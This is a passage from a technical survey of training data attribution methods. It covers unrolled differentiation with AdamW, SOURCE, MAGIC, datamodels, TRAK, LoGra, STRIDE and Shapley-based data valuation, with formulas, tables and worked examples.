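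The largest correctable error came from existing formulas assuming plain gradient descent even when the model was trained with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Deleting an example therefore changes the size of later steps as well as their starting point, and the effect is no longer linear in the example's gradient. The corrected method, AdamW-influence, also tracks how the change passes through the two running averages. The table gives rank correlations between estimated and true effects at the highest and lowest learning rates tested.

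| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, digits | $10^{-5}$ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | $10^{-3}$ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, digits | $10^{-5}$ | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-4}$ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | $10^{-5}$ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
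| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped everywhere, but the learning rate mattered just as much. Like influence functions, unrolling extrapolates from a tiny change in an example's weight. A higher learning rate makes the extrapolation less accurate at each step, and every later step adds to the error. In the digit experiments, AdamW-influence ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates for examples used near the end of training, but it did much worse for early examples.

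Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of each example's error that requires no retraining. On the digit networks, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89. A user could therefore identify which scores are less reliable.

### SOURCE

SOURCE, the method from *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, avoids storing every step by dividing training into a few segments. Within each segment, it assumes the gradients and Hessians vary randomly around fixed averages. All the steps in a segment then apply roughly the same matrix, so their combined effect has a closed form.

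Suppose segment $l$ has $K_l$ steps at learning rate $\eta_l$, with average Hessian $\bar H_l$ and average gradient $\bar g_{k,l}$ for example $k$. For small steps, $(I-\eta_l\bar H_l)^{K_l}$ is close to $e^{-\eta_lK_l\bar H_l}$. Adding up the geometric series within each segment, and carrying the result through the later segments, gives

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon}\approx-\frac1n\sum_l\Big[\prod_{m>l}e^{-\eta_mK_m\bar H_m}\Big]\big(I-e^{-\eta_lK_l\bar H_l}\big)\bar H_l^{-1}\,\bar g_{k,l}.$$

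With a single segment, this resembles an influence function but treats flat directions differently. If training runs for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the multiplier in a direction with curvature 1 is 1, the same as in the inverse Hessian. With curvature 0.001, it is 95 instead of the inverse Hessian's 1,000, because training did not last long enough to converge in that direction. The length of training thus has the effect of damping, so the user doesn't have to guess a damping constant.

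The segments can also match actual stages of training. If a model trains on one dataset and then on another, an ordinary influence function assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both. SOURCE accounts for the possibility that the second stage erases part of what the model learned in the first.

The experiments with SOURCE used six checkpoints and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. Because SOURCE computes gradients and curvature factors at several checkpoints instead of one, it takes several times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function, but it needs far less memory than full unrolling. In tests on regression, images and text, it predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods did, most clearly for models that had not converged or had trained in stages.

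### MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the unrolled derivative exactly. Most attribution methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average over random seeds. MAGIC instead fixes the starting parameters and the order of the data, and predicts how this particular model would have turned out with different data. Because this leaves no randomness in training, a perfect method could in principle predict every retraining result.

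The recursion is the same backward pass, except that it covers the optimizer's running averages as well as the parameters. The REPLAY algorithm makes the memory manageable. *GUILD* (2026) describes it as storing only a few checkpoints and recreating any other state by rerunning the training steps after the nearest earlier checkpoint. For $T$ steps, memory grows with $\log T$ and computation with $T\log T$, so a run of 10,000 steps needs on the order of a dozen saved states. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) reports that REPLAY can handle billions of parameters and thousands of training steps.

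One query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 test image, a query took about 15 minutes on a single Nvidia A100 processor, and both EK-FAC and TRAK were 20 to 100 times slower. With enough queries, those two methods become faster because their total compute stays roughly constant, while a thousand queries with this method would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

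Ilyas and Engstrom measured MAGIC's accuracy by removing random 1% subsets of the training data and retraining with the same seed. On CIFAR-10, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned with LoRA, it reached 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than guessing. MAGIC's estimates also had the right size, whereas the others needed rescaling. Its accuracy fell when the removed subsets grew to 20% of the data, as we would expect from a linear estimate.

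Part of this gap arises because the test measures how well a method predicts the result of training with one fixed seed, while TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict the average over seeds. MAGIC can also estimate that average by running with several seeds and averaging the results, but this takes several times as much compute.

MAGIC also requires training to be *smooth*, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the output. Many standard training recipes are not smooth, and finding a smooth variant can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was often enough to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then exclude all data from those first steps.

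### Sharing one backward pass among many queries

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed per query. It arranges the scores of $k$ queries and $n$ training examples in a matrix $Y$ with one row per query. MAGIC computes one row per backward pass. Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of query gradients gives the sum of the corresponding rows with the same weights. If the rows are similar, a few such sums can contain most of the information in the matrix.

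Suppose two queries have the true rows $(3,-3,1,-1)$ and $(3,-3,-1,1)$. One backward pass on the sum of the two gradients returns $(6,-6,0,0)$. For both queries, the best estimate that is a multiple of this vector is $(3,-3,0,0)$, which has a correlation of 0.95 with each true row but loses everything that distinguishes them. One extra forward pass through training is enough to find the right multiple for every query.

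The best sums to measure depend on the goal. Minimizing the total squared error in $Y$ means concentrating on queries with large scores, whereas the LDS treats all queries equally. Chen and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm for each goal. MAGE uses the main directions of variation among the query gradients. SPELL begins the same way, then gives less weight to queries whose estimated rows are long. Chen and colleagues report that each algorithm beat existing alternatives on its own objective in tests on a CIFAR-10 classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. The algorithms save less when the queries have little in common.

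### Long training runs

MAGIC's best results come from small image classifiers and fine-tuning. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues applied it to pretraining from scratch in *MathaMAGICal* (2026). They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 and 152 million parameters on equal parts of web text and synthetic arithmetic, and scored the training data in blocks of 512 tokens. The queries were problems that required adding and then multiplying, an order the training data never contained.

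Over the full run of the smaller model, the calculation overflowed. The backward vector grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. At 0.45%, it would grow by a factor of more than $10^{59}$ over 30,518 steps, while the largest number in single precision is about $3\times10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the vector's length prevented the overflow, but accuracy remained low, with an LDS of 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. Each LDS was computed from only 12 retrained subsets, so neither differs reliably from zero.

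Short windows worked much better. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of the larger model, ranging from before it could solve any of the problems to when it could solve most of them. They trained for 100 more steps from each checkpoint and applied attribution only to those steps. The median LDS was 0.86 in the window where the skill first appeared and at least 0.99 in the other three. On the same kind of test, gradient dot products at a single checkpoint scored near zero. With the smaller model, the median LDS was 0.99 for a 25-step window but −0.08 for a 400-step window. The longer window also used smaller batches, so length may not be the only cause of the drop.

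Even an accurate ranking applied only to the training run it came from. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks for runs with a different seed, batch size or optimizer, the rank correlations were between −0.01 and 0.09. Patterns across types of data did repeat between runs. Worked examples and isolated arithmetic facts were each at least twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, and equally common among the most harmful 5%.

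Deleting entire types showed their net value more clearly. After further training without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when the team deleted random blocks instead. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them for the format as well as the arithmetic.

### How influence changes over pretraining

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked for patterns of this kind without choosing a query. They ask how much each step moves the model toward its own final parameters, $\theta_T$. The contribution of a batch is the fall in squared distance:

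$$\|\theta_T-\theta_t\|^2-\|\theta_T-\theta_{t+1}\|^2.$$

If we assume plain gradient descent, this divides into one score per example, which is high when the example's step points toward the final parameters and negative when it points away. Like TracIn, the method uses saved checkpoints instead of every training step. On the smallest model, the rank correlation between the approximate and exact scores was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late.

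They applied the measure to 18 training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 public checkpoints per run. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Almost every example moved the model toward its final state until about step 70,000, but by the end 8% to 10% moved it away.

The type of influential text also changed during training. Early on, science and computing pages were common among the lowest-scoring 5% of examples. Later, books and literature became more common in that group, while science and computing pages became more common among the highest-scoring 5%. Difficult texts contributed most in the middle of training. Larger models went through some of these changes earlier. The broad pattern held across random seeds, though changing the order of the data altered it somewhat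 more than changing the initial parameters did.

TracIn-style scores did not consistently show this shift. They depended heavily on the query. When the target was science texts, science examples ranked highest early in training. The two measures define influence differently, and distance between parameters is only a rough guide to behavior, because parameters can move far and leave a model's outputs almost unchanged. Some developers already add more science and code late in pretraining, and Nishida and colleagues see their results as support for this practice. But they did not train any models on a different schedule, so their results cannot show that the practice produces a better model.

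## Datamodels and TRAK: predicting the results of retraining

Influence functions and unrolling use the mathematics of training to work out how different data would have changed a model. Another approach is to run experiments. We can train many models on random subsets of a dataset, record each model's output on a query, and fit a formula that predicts this output from the list of training examples used. This formula is called a *datamodel*.

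### Fitting a datamodel

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, introduced the following procedure.

1. Draw a random subset $S_j$ that contains a fraction $\alpha$ of the training set.
2. Train a new model on $S_j$ from scratch and record its output $f_q(S_j)$ on the query.
3. Repeat this $m$ times. The same $m$ models can serve every query.
4. Write each subset as a vector $\mathbf{1}_{S_j}$, with a 1 for every training example it includes and a 0 for every other.
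5. Fit one weight per training example by solving

$$\min_{w,\,w_0}\;\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(w^\top\mathbf{1}_{S_j}+w_0-f_q(S_j)\big)^2+\lambda\|w\|_1.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of example $i$. The penalty $\|w\|_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, sets many weights to exactly zero, on the assumption that the model's output on a query depends on a small part of the training data. Without the penalty, the regression fits noise. On CIFAR-10, an unpenalized fit to 300,000 models predicted the results of training on new subsets less accurately than a penalized fit to 10,000.

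For image classifiers, the output was the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. Ilyas and colleagues preferred it to recording only whether the prediction was correct because the margin reflects the model's confidence and suits least-squares regression.

They trained nearly four million networks, on CIFAR-10 and on a set of satellite photographs.

| Share of the data in each subset | Models for CIFAR-10 | Models for satellite photographs |
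|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | – |
| 20% | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 300,000 |

This was possible only because the networks were small. Training one on half of CIFAR-10 took 17 seconds on an Nvidia A100 processor, so a machine with eight A100s could train 40,000 networks a day.

To test the datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues drew new subsets, trained 100 networks on each, and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. Pooling many test images raised this correlation, because some images have high margins whatever the subset, but the linear relationship also held within single images.

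Predicting the effect of a deliberate deletion is harder, because the datamodel was fitted only to random subsets. The team removed between 10 and 1,280 images at a time, chosen for their high or low scores under several methods. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.98 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on the satellite photographs.

### How few images decide a prediction

Ilyas and colleagues also used datamodels to search for the smallest set of training images whose removal would make a network misclassify a given test image. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the 10 training images with the largest weights, then the top 20, the top 40 and so on, retraining each time. They interpolated to find how many removals would bring the average margin to zero, then added 20% to that number for safety. For over 90% of the test images, retraining confirmed that removing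 this many was enough to cause misclassification.

For about half of the test images, removing 250 or fewer of the 50,000 training images was enough to flip the model's prediction. (The paper's introduction gives this number as under 200.) For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best alternative method needed more than 600 to flip the same share. These counts are upper bounds, since a smaller set might also work. Changing labels had a stronger effect than removing images, and for half of the test images, 35 wrong labels were enough.

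The training images with the largest weights often looked like the test image. Ilyas and colleagues showed annotators the ten highest-weighted training images for each test image. For about 10% of the test images, most annotators agreed that one of these training images came from the same scene. This overlap is a flaw in CIFAR-10, since a test image should not have a near-copy in the training set.

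### Subset size and repeated data

The fraction $\alpha$ affects what the weights mean. Suppose a large training set contains ten copies of an image, and the query's output is 1 if the model trained on at least one copy and 0 otherwise. Deleting one copy doesn't change the output, so each copy's leave-one-out effect is zero. In an unpenalized datamodel, a copy's weight is the probability that a random subset contains none of the other nine. This probability is $0.5^9$, or about 0.002, when each subset has half of the data, and $0.9^9$, or about 0.39, when each has a tenth.

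Small subsets therefore reveal influence that many examples share. In one CIFAR-10 example, the datamodel fitted to 10% subsets picked out a group of near-duplicates that the 50% version missed. Small subsets can also exaggerate shared influence. The ten weights of 0.39 add up to 3.9, although deleting all ten copies from the full training set lowers the output by only 1. Nonlinear datamodels can represent such overlap directly. Large subsets are better at isolating the few images that an unusual query depends on.

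### Memorization and rare examples

Two years earlier, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, had used random subsets to study why networks fit even mislabeled images. They measured how much a model memorizes the label of example $i$ by

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=\Pr[\text{correct on } z_i \mid z_i\in S]-\Pr[\text{correct on } z_i \mid z_i\notin S].$$

A value near 1 means that models get the example right only if they have trained on it. This is a form of self-influence that measures accuracy instead of loss and is estimated by retraining instead of with an inverse Hessian.

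To avoid leave-one-out retraining, Feldman and Zhang trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Each model then counts as a run with those examples and without the other 30%. Training 2,000 models on ImageNet gave about 1,400 runs with any given image and 600 without it. Replacing $z_i$ with a test image in the formula gives the influence of a training image on that test image.

Ilyas and colleagues later proved that, if each subset contains half the training data and enough models are trained, this difference of averages matches, up to a constant factor, the weights of a datamodel fit to correctness without a penalty. In practice, their penalized regression on margins predicted outputs better.

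About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. The highest-scoring images were a mix of unusual examples, ambiguous ones and labeling errors.

Feldman had proposed in 2019 that such memorization is necessary when a dataset has a *long tail*, meaning many rare kinds of example. If only one training photograph shows a bobsled from an odd angle, a model that memorizes its label will do better on similar test photographs. But during training, nothing distinguishes that photograph from a mislabeled one, so the model has to memorize both.

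This theory predicts that many test images should depend on a single training image. On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found 1,462 test images whose chance of correct classification rose by at least 15 percentage points because of a memorized training image of the same class. For 1,298 of them, only one training image had an effect that large. When they removed all the training images that had such effects from CIFAR-100, accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72% to 45%. This drop accounted for nearly all of the loss in overall accuracy.

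Some of these pairs result from how people collected the photographs. Pairs with influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or images from the same series. More than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes, as the theory predicts.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained only that layer on each subset. This found 38 training images with a memorization score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for full retraining. The frozen layers had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out at the last layer removed little of its effect. Attribution methods that use only the last layer, as TracIn did on ImageNet, may therefore miss much of a training example's influence.

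### Deriving TRAK

Datamodels need too many training runs for most uses. Park and colleagues designed TRAK, short for "Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel", to make similar predictions from a few trained models. TRAK approximates the network near its trained parameters $\theta^\star$ with a logistic regression, because the effect of removing a training example is easy to estimate for logistic regression.

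The first step is to linearize the model's output. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on example $i$. TRAK uses the logit of that probability:

$$f_i(\theta)=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},\qquad \ell_i=-\log p_i=\log\big(1+e^{-f_i}\big).$$

With this choice, the training loss has the same form as the loss in logistic regression, however many classes there are. Near $\theta^\star$, the logit is approximately linear in the parameters:

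$$f_i(\theta)\approx f_i(\theta^\star)+g_i^\top(\theta-\theta^\star),\qquad g_i=\nabla f_i(\theta^\star).$$

Training the linearized model is a logistic regression in which the gradients $g_i$ serve as the inputs.

Linearizing the loss itself would leave the training objective with no minimum, so there would be no optimum to compare before and after removing training examples. The logit is also more informative when the model is confident. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-p_i)\,g_i$, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the logit, so at $p_i=0.999$ the loss gradient is a thousandth as long as the logit gradient.

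The second step reduces the dimension of the gradients. Each $g_i$ has one entry per parameter, possibly billions. TRAK uses a random matrix $P$ with $k$ columns to compute $\phi_i=P^\top g_i$, which has only $k$ entries, where $k$ might be a few thousand. The entries of $P$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

Such a projection approximately preserves inner products, apart from a constant factor that cancels out later. Take two gradients $u$ and $v$, and one column $r$ of $P$. Then

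$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r^\top u)(r^\top v)\big]=\sum_{a,b}u_a v_b\,\mathbb{E}[r_a r_b]=\sum_a u_a v_a=u^\top v,$$

because $\mathbb{E}[r_a r_b]$ is 1 when $a=b$ and 0 otherwise. One column gives a very noisy estimate, but averaging over $k$ columns reduces its standard deviation to at most $\sqrt{2/k}\,\|u\|\|v\|$. With $k=4{,}096$, this is about 2% of the product of the two lengths, whether the model has a million parameters or a billion. The projection can still lose a weak relationship between two long gradients, such as a cosine of 0.01.

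Gradient descent on the linearized model moves the parameters only along linear combinations of the training gradients $g_i$, so the query's logit changes by a weighted sum of the inner products between the query's gradient and each $g_i$.

The third step treats the projected gradients as the inputs of an ordinary logistic regression, and the fourth estimates what happens when we remove example $i$. Stack the $\phi_i$ as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, and let $R$ be the diagonal matrix with entries $p_i(1-p_i)$. One Newton step on the remaining examples gives

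$$f_q(\text{with } i)-f_q(\text{without } i)\approx\frac{\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top R\,\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i}{1-h_i}\,(1-p_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the leverage that also appears in rescaled influence functions. Park and colleagues found that $R$ and the denominator made little difference in their tests, so they dropped both:

$$\tau_i(q)=\phi_q^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi_i\,(1-p_i).$$

A positive score means the example raises the logit of the correct answer. Without the denominator, the scores no longer correct for leverage, so they are better for ranking examples than for predicting the size of an effect.

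For a small case with $k=2$, let the query have the projected gradient $(1,0)$ and take three training examples.

| Projected gradient | $1-p_i$ | Score without the factor $1-p_i$ | TRAK score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.1 | 0.444 | 0.044 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.111 | −0.056 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.056 |

The first example points in the same direction as the query, but the model already classifies it confidently, so it ranks below the third. The second example is perpendicular to the query but has a negative score, because training without it would lower the second parameter and slightly raise the first to keep fitting the third example. The increase in the first parameter would help the query.

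The fifth step averages over several models to reduce variation caused by random seeds rather than the data. Park and colleagues trained each model on a different random subset, which also helps with duplicated examples. They averaged the factors $1-p_i$ and the rest of the formula separately, then multiplied the two averages. Saved checkpoints from one run can replace some of the separate models. Finally, TRAK moves every score toward zero by a fixed amount, and scores smaller in magnitude than that amount become zero. The amount used is the one that gives the best linear datamodeling score (LDS) on the models already trained.

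### How well TRAK worked, and where linearization fails

In 2023, Park and colleagues tested TRAK and other methods on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and on a fine-tuned BERT, an early language model. They measured the LDS with 100 subsets of half the data and five models per subset. TRAK was about as accurate as datamodels and took, on average, less than a hundredth of the computation. Influence functions and TracIn scored far lower. TRAK's scores also correlated with the datamodel weights, but the other methods' scores did not. Later results have been less favorable. On the fine-tuned Gemma-2B in MAGIC's fixed-seed test, TRAK did no better than guessing.

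TRAK depends on the linear approximation staying accurate over the distance that retraining would move the parameters. The approximation can fail in the two-weight network with output $w_1w_2$. At $w_1=w_2=0.5$, the output is 0.25. If retraining moved both weights to 1, the linear approximation would predict 0.75, but the true output would be 1. At $w_1=w_2=0$, both derivatives are zero, so the linearized model predicts that changing the training data would not affect the output.

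In a large network, linearization keeps the gradients $g_i$ fixed, but retraining on different data can change them because the network may learn different features. Feldman and Zhang's frozen layers had a related problem, because they kept features learned from an image after it was removed. TRAK should be less affected, because it uses gradients from the whole network and some of its models never trained on the image in question. Park and colleagues point to earlier evidence that linearization can be fairly accurate for networks with many more parameters than they need. This evidence is weaker for cases where removing data changes which features the network learns.

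### LoGra: projecting one layer at a time

Random projection is hard to scale to language models. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, compressing the gradient to 4,096 numbers requires a random matrix with $6.9\times10^{10}$ entries, or 275 gigabytes. Software can generate the matrix piece by piece instead of storing it, but it still has to do the multiplications for every training example.

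*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced LoGra, a projection method that made influence functions practical for models with billions of parameters. Like K-FAC, it uses the product structure of a layer's gradient, written here as a sum of $s_t a_t^\top$ over the tokens, with $s_t$ for the output gradient and $a_t$ for the input. LoGra projects the two vectors separately:

$$\sum_t s_t a_t^\top\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sum_t (P_{\text{out}}^\top s_t)(P_{\text{in}}^\top a_t)^\top.$$

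If each projection keeps 64 numbers, the result is a 64 × 64 matrix, again with 4,096 entries. The two random matrices together have only about 524,000 entries, and the software doesn't need to build the full gradient. It then calculates influence from the compressed gradients, which it can store for later queries. TrackStar, a method for tracing facts, also uses projected gradients.

LoGra's more efficient projection makes some comparisons noisier. If two tokens have the same input vector but perpendicular output gradients, the inner product of their weight gradients is zero. LoGra's estimate typically differs from zero by about one eighth of the product of the weight gradients' lengths, compared with one sixty-fourth for an unstructured projection of the same total size. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* nevertheless reports that LoGra's accuracy was competitive with that of more computationally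 demanding methods in tests that changed the training data.

### STRIDE: many examples from few measurements

*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) returned to measuring subsets, but replaced the retrained models with imitations that take less compute. It also used far fewer subsets than training examples. In its largest experiment, 1,000 subsets covered about 11.4 million blocks of text, with each block in ten subsets.

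For each subset, STRIDE learns a *steering operator*, a small adjustment to the internal activations of one frozen model. Training the operators combines three goals. Each operator should make the model better at predicting the text in its subset and leave predictions on other text unchanged, and the effects of all the operators should be close to sums of effects of single examples. For a new query, STRIDE applies each operator $j$ in turn and records the fall in loss, $y_j$. It then solves

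$$\min_w\;\tfrac12\|y-Mw\|_2^2+\lambda\|w\|_1,$$

where $M_{ji}$ is 1 if subset $j$ contains example $i$ and 0 otherwise.

This has far more unknowns than measurements, but it can work if only a few examples are influential. Suppose there are four subsets and six examples, and each example belongs to a different pair of subsets. If only subsets 1 and 3 respond, and by equal amounts, the simplest explanation is the one example that belongs to both. If all four subsets respond equally, there is no unique answer, because the cause could be the examples in pairs (1, 3) and (2, 4), or those in (1, 2) and (3, 4). According to the theory, finding $s$ influential examples among $n$ takes on the order of $s\log(n/s)$ measurements. For $s=50$ and $n$ = 11.4 million, that is about 617, ignoring constants.

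Dagli and colleagues used 500 queries to test STRIDE on four language models that they had trained on 2.7 to 18.2 billion tokens. The table shows the LDS for each model size and the computing time for the largest model, in hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

| Method | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.38B | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 0.158 | 0.179 | 0.160 | 0.167 | 9.9 |
| AirRep | 0.141 | 0.159 | 0.144 | – | 116.1 (estimated) |
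| LoGra | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.114 | 0.114 | 52.3 (estimated) |
| General text embeddings | 0.101 | 0.113 | 0.103 | 0.128 | 3.0 |
| Word matching | 0.084 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.089 | 8.3 |

STRIDE had the highest score at every size, and its running time was about a twelfth of AirRep's and a fifth of LoGra's. The AirRep and LoGra times are extrapolated from partial runs. Most of STRIDE's 9.9 hours went into learning the operators, so another 500 queries would take less than an hour.

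However, all the scores are low. An LDS of 0.17 means that the predictions rank the retraining results only slightly better than chance. For the largest model, general text embeddings, which measure resemblance without using the model, reached 0.128 in under a third of STRIDE's time. LoGra may be able to do better than its result here, since it kept only eight numbers per projection and covered only some of each model's layers.

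In a second test, Dagli and colleagues took one training step on the highest-ranked examples and compared the change in the query's log-probability with the change after a step on random examples. The difference was never larger than 0.013 per token. It was usually negative, which they interpret as a success, but by their formula a negative value means the random examples helped more.

This weakness is partly because the operators are trained without any retrained models, so they approximate retraining only as far as the three training goals capture it. The goal of additive effects also favors the kind of structure that scores well on the LDS, and dropping that goal lowered the LDS to between 0.09 and 0.11.

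In fine-tuning tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B, STRIDE beat AirRep on two datasets and lost on two. The assumption that few examples matter also looks doubtful in these tests, because the typical query had between about 17,000 and 81,000 training examples with nonzero scores, far more than 1,000 measurements can determine. When Dagli and colleagues planted copies of test problems in the fine-tuning data, STRIDE found 33% of them and LoGra found 62%. Together they found 74%, so each method found some copies that the other missed.

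## Shapley values for training data

Most attribution scores estimate how a model's behavior would change if its training data were different. Dividing a payment among the people who supplied the data is a different problem, because the shares must add up to the whole. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for such divisions in 1953. Players join a team one at a time in random order, and each receives the amount their arrival adds to the team's earnings. A player's *Shapley value* is the average of this amount over all possible orders.

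For training data, the players are the $n$ examples. A *utility function* $U(S)$ takes the place of the earnings. It is usually the accuracy, on a separate validation set, of a model trained on the subset $S$. If $P_i^\pi$ is the set of examples that come before example $i$ in the order $\pi$, then

$$\mathrm{SV}_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_\pi\big[U(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\})-U(P_i^\pi)\big].$$

Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four axioms:

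- Efficiency: the values add up to the utility of the full dataset, counting the utility of no data as zero.
- Symmetry: two examples that add the same amount to every subset have the same value.
- Null player: an example that adds nothing to any subset has a value of zero.
- Linearity: if the utility is a sum of two utilities, each example's value is the sum of its two values.

### A case with duplicates

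Suppose $A$ and $A'$ are duplicates and $B$ is different. Training on one or both duplicates raises accuracy by 0.6, training on $B$ alone raises it by 0.3, and training on $B$ with at least one duplicate raises it by 0.8. The table shows how much accuracy each example adds in each order.

| Order | $A$ | $A'$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A, A', B$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| $A, B, A'$ | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
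| $A', A, B$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| $A', B, A$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| $B, A, A'$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| $B, A', A$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Shapley value (average) | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0.233 |
| Leave-one-out value | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The leave-one-out values are right for deciding which single example to delete, since deleting either duplicate leaves accuracy unchanged, while deleting $B$ lowers it by 0.2. They are a poor basis for payment, because the suppliers of $A$ and $A'$ would get nothing for data that the model needs. The Shapley values add up to 0.8 and divide the credit for the duplicated content equally. But they don't predict the effects of deletions. Removing $A$ alone doesn't change accuracy, and removing both duplicates lowers it by 0.5, although their Shapley values add up to 0.567.

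### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied this rule to training data in *What is your data worth?* and named the result *Data Shapley*. They argued that symmetry, linearity and the null-player condition determine the values up to a constant. Leave-one-out satisfies all three conditions, although they argued that it does not. It fails only efficiency, the requirement that the values add up to the total, so the case for Shapley values depends on whether that requirement is necessary.

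Exact values require the utility of every subset, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate them with *truncated Monte Carlo* sampling:

1. Put the examples in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time, retrain after each addition, and record the change in performance.
3. When performance comes within a chosen tolerance of the full model's, stop training and record zero for all remaining examples.
4. Repeat with new orders and average each example's results.

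Truncation saves training runs because later examples usually add little, but the method still needs many. *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) gives a worst-case bound for sampling without truncation. If an example can raise accuracy by anything from 0 to 1, estimating 1,000 values to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 53,000 orders, or 53 million training runs. An error of 0.01 is still at least ten times the average value, which cannot exceed 0.001.

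Ghorbani and Zou tested Data Shapley on three datasets with some wrong labels. Checking examples in order of Data Shapley value, lowest first, found the errors sooner than checking them in leave-one-out order, which was about as slow as random order on two of the three models. They also predicted cancer diagnoses from British health records, and removing the lowest-valued patients from the training data improved the predictions. When they valued whole health centers for predicting colon cancer, Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the full population, but in Nottingham it did not differ significantly between healthy and diagnosed patients.

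### An exact formula for nearest neighbors

A nearest-neighbor classifier labels a new point by a vote of the $K$ closest training examples. For this classifier, Jia and colleagues found that one sort of the data gives every Shapley value exactly. Take $K=1$ and a single validation point. The utility is 1 if the nearest example in the subset has the correct label and 0 otherwise. Number the training examples from nearest to farthest, and let $m_i$ be 1 if example $i$ has the correct label and 0 if not. Then

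$$\mathrm{SV}_n=\frac{m_n}{n},\qquad \mathrm{SV}_i=\mathrm{SV}_{i+1}+\frac{m_i-m_{i+1}}{i}.$$

The farthest example affects the prediction only if it arrives first, which has probability $1/n$. Replacing example $i+1$ with example $i$ can change the prediction only if none of the $i-1$ nearer examples has arrived, which has probability $1/i$. For larger $K$, $1/i$ is multiplied by $\min(K,i)/K$.

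With three examples whose labels are correct, wrong and correct, the values are $5/6$, $-1/6$ and $1/3$. They add up to 1, the utility of the full training set. Because Shapley values are linear in the utility, we can average them over the points in a validation set to get values for the whole set.

The calculation takes on the order of $n\log n$ steps per validation point, and Jia and colleagues ran their algorithms on up to 10 million examples. However, an example that helps a nearest-neighbor classifier may not help a neural network trained on the same data.

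### Data Banzhaf and noisy training

Random seeds make the utility itself noisy. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) estimated the values of CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the training seed. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Shapley values, so a second run would give an almost unrelated ranking.

Shapley values give the same total weight to each subset size. With 1,000 examples, the empty set therefore has as much weight as all the subsets of 500 examples together, and noise in a few heavily weighted utilities can change the ranking. The *Banzhaf value*, from a 1964 voting-power measure, weights all subsets equally:

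$$\mathrm{BV}_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\not\ni i}\big[U(S\cup\{i\})-U(S)\big].$$

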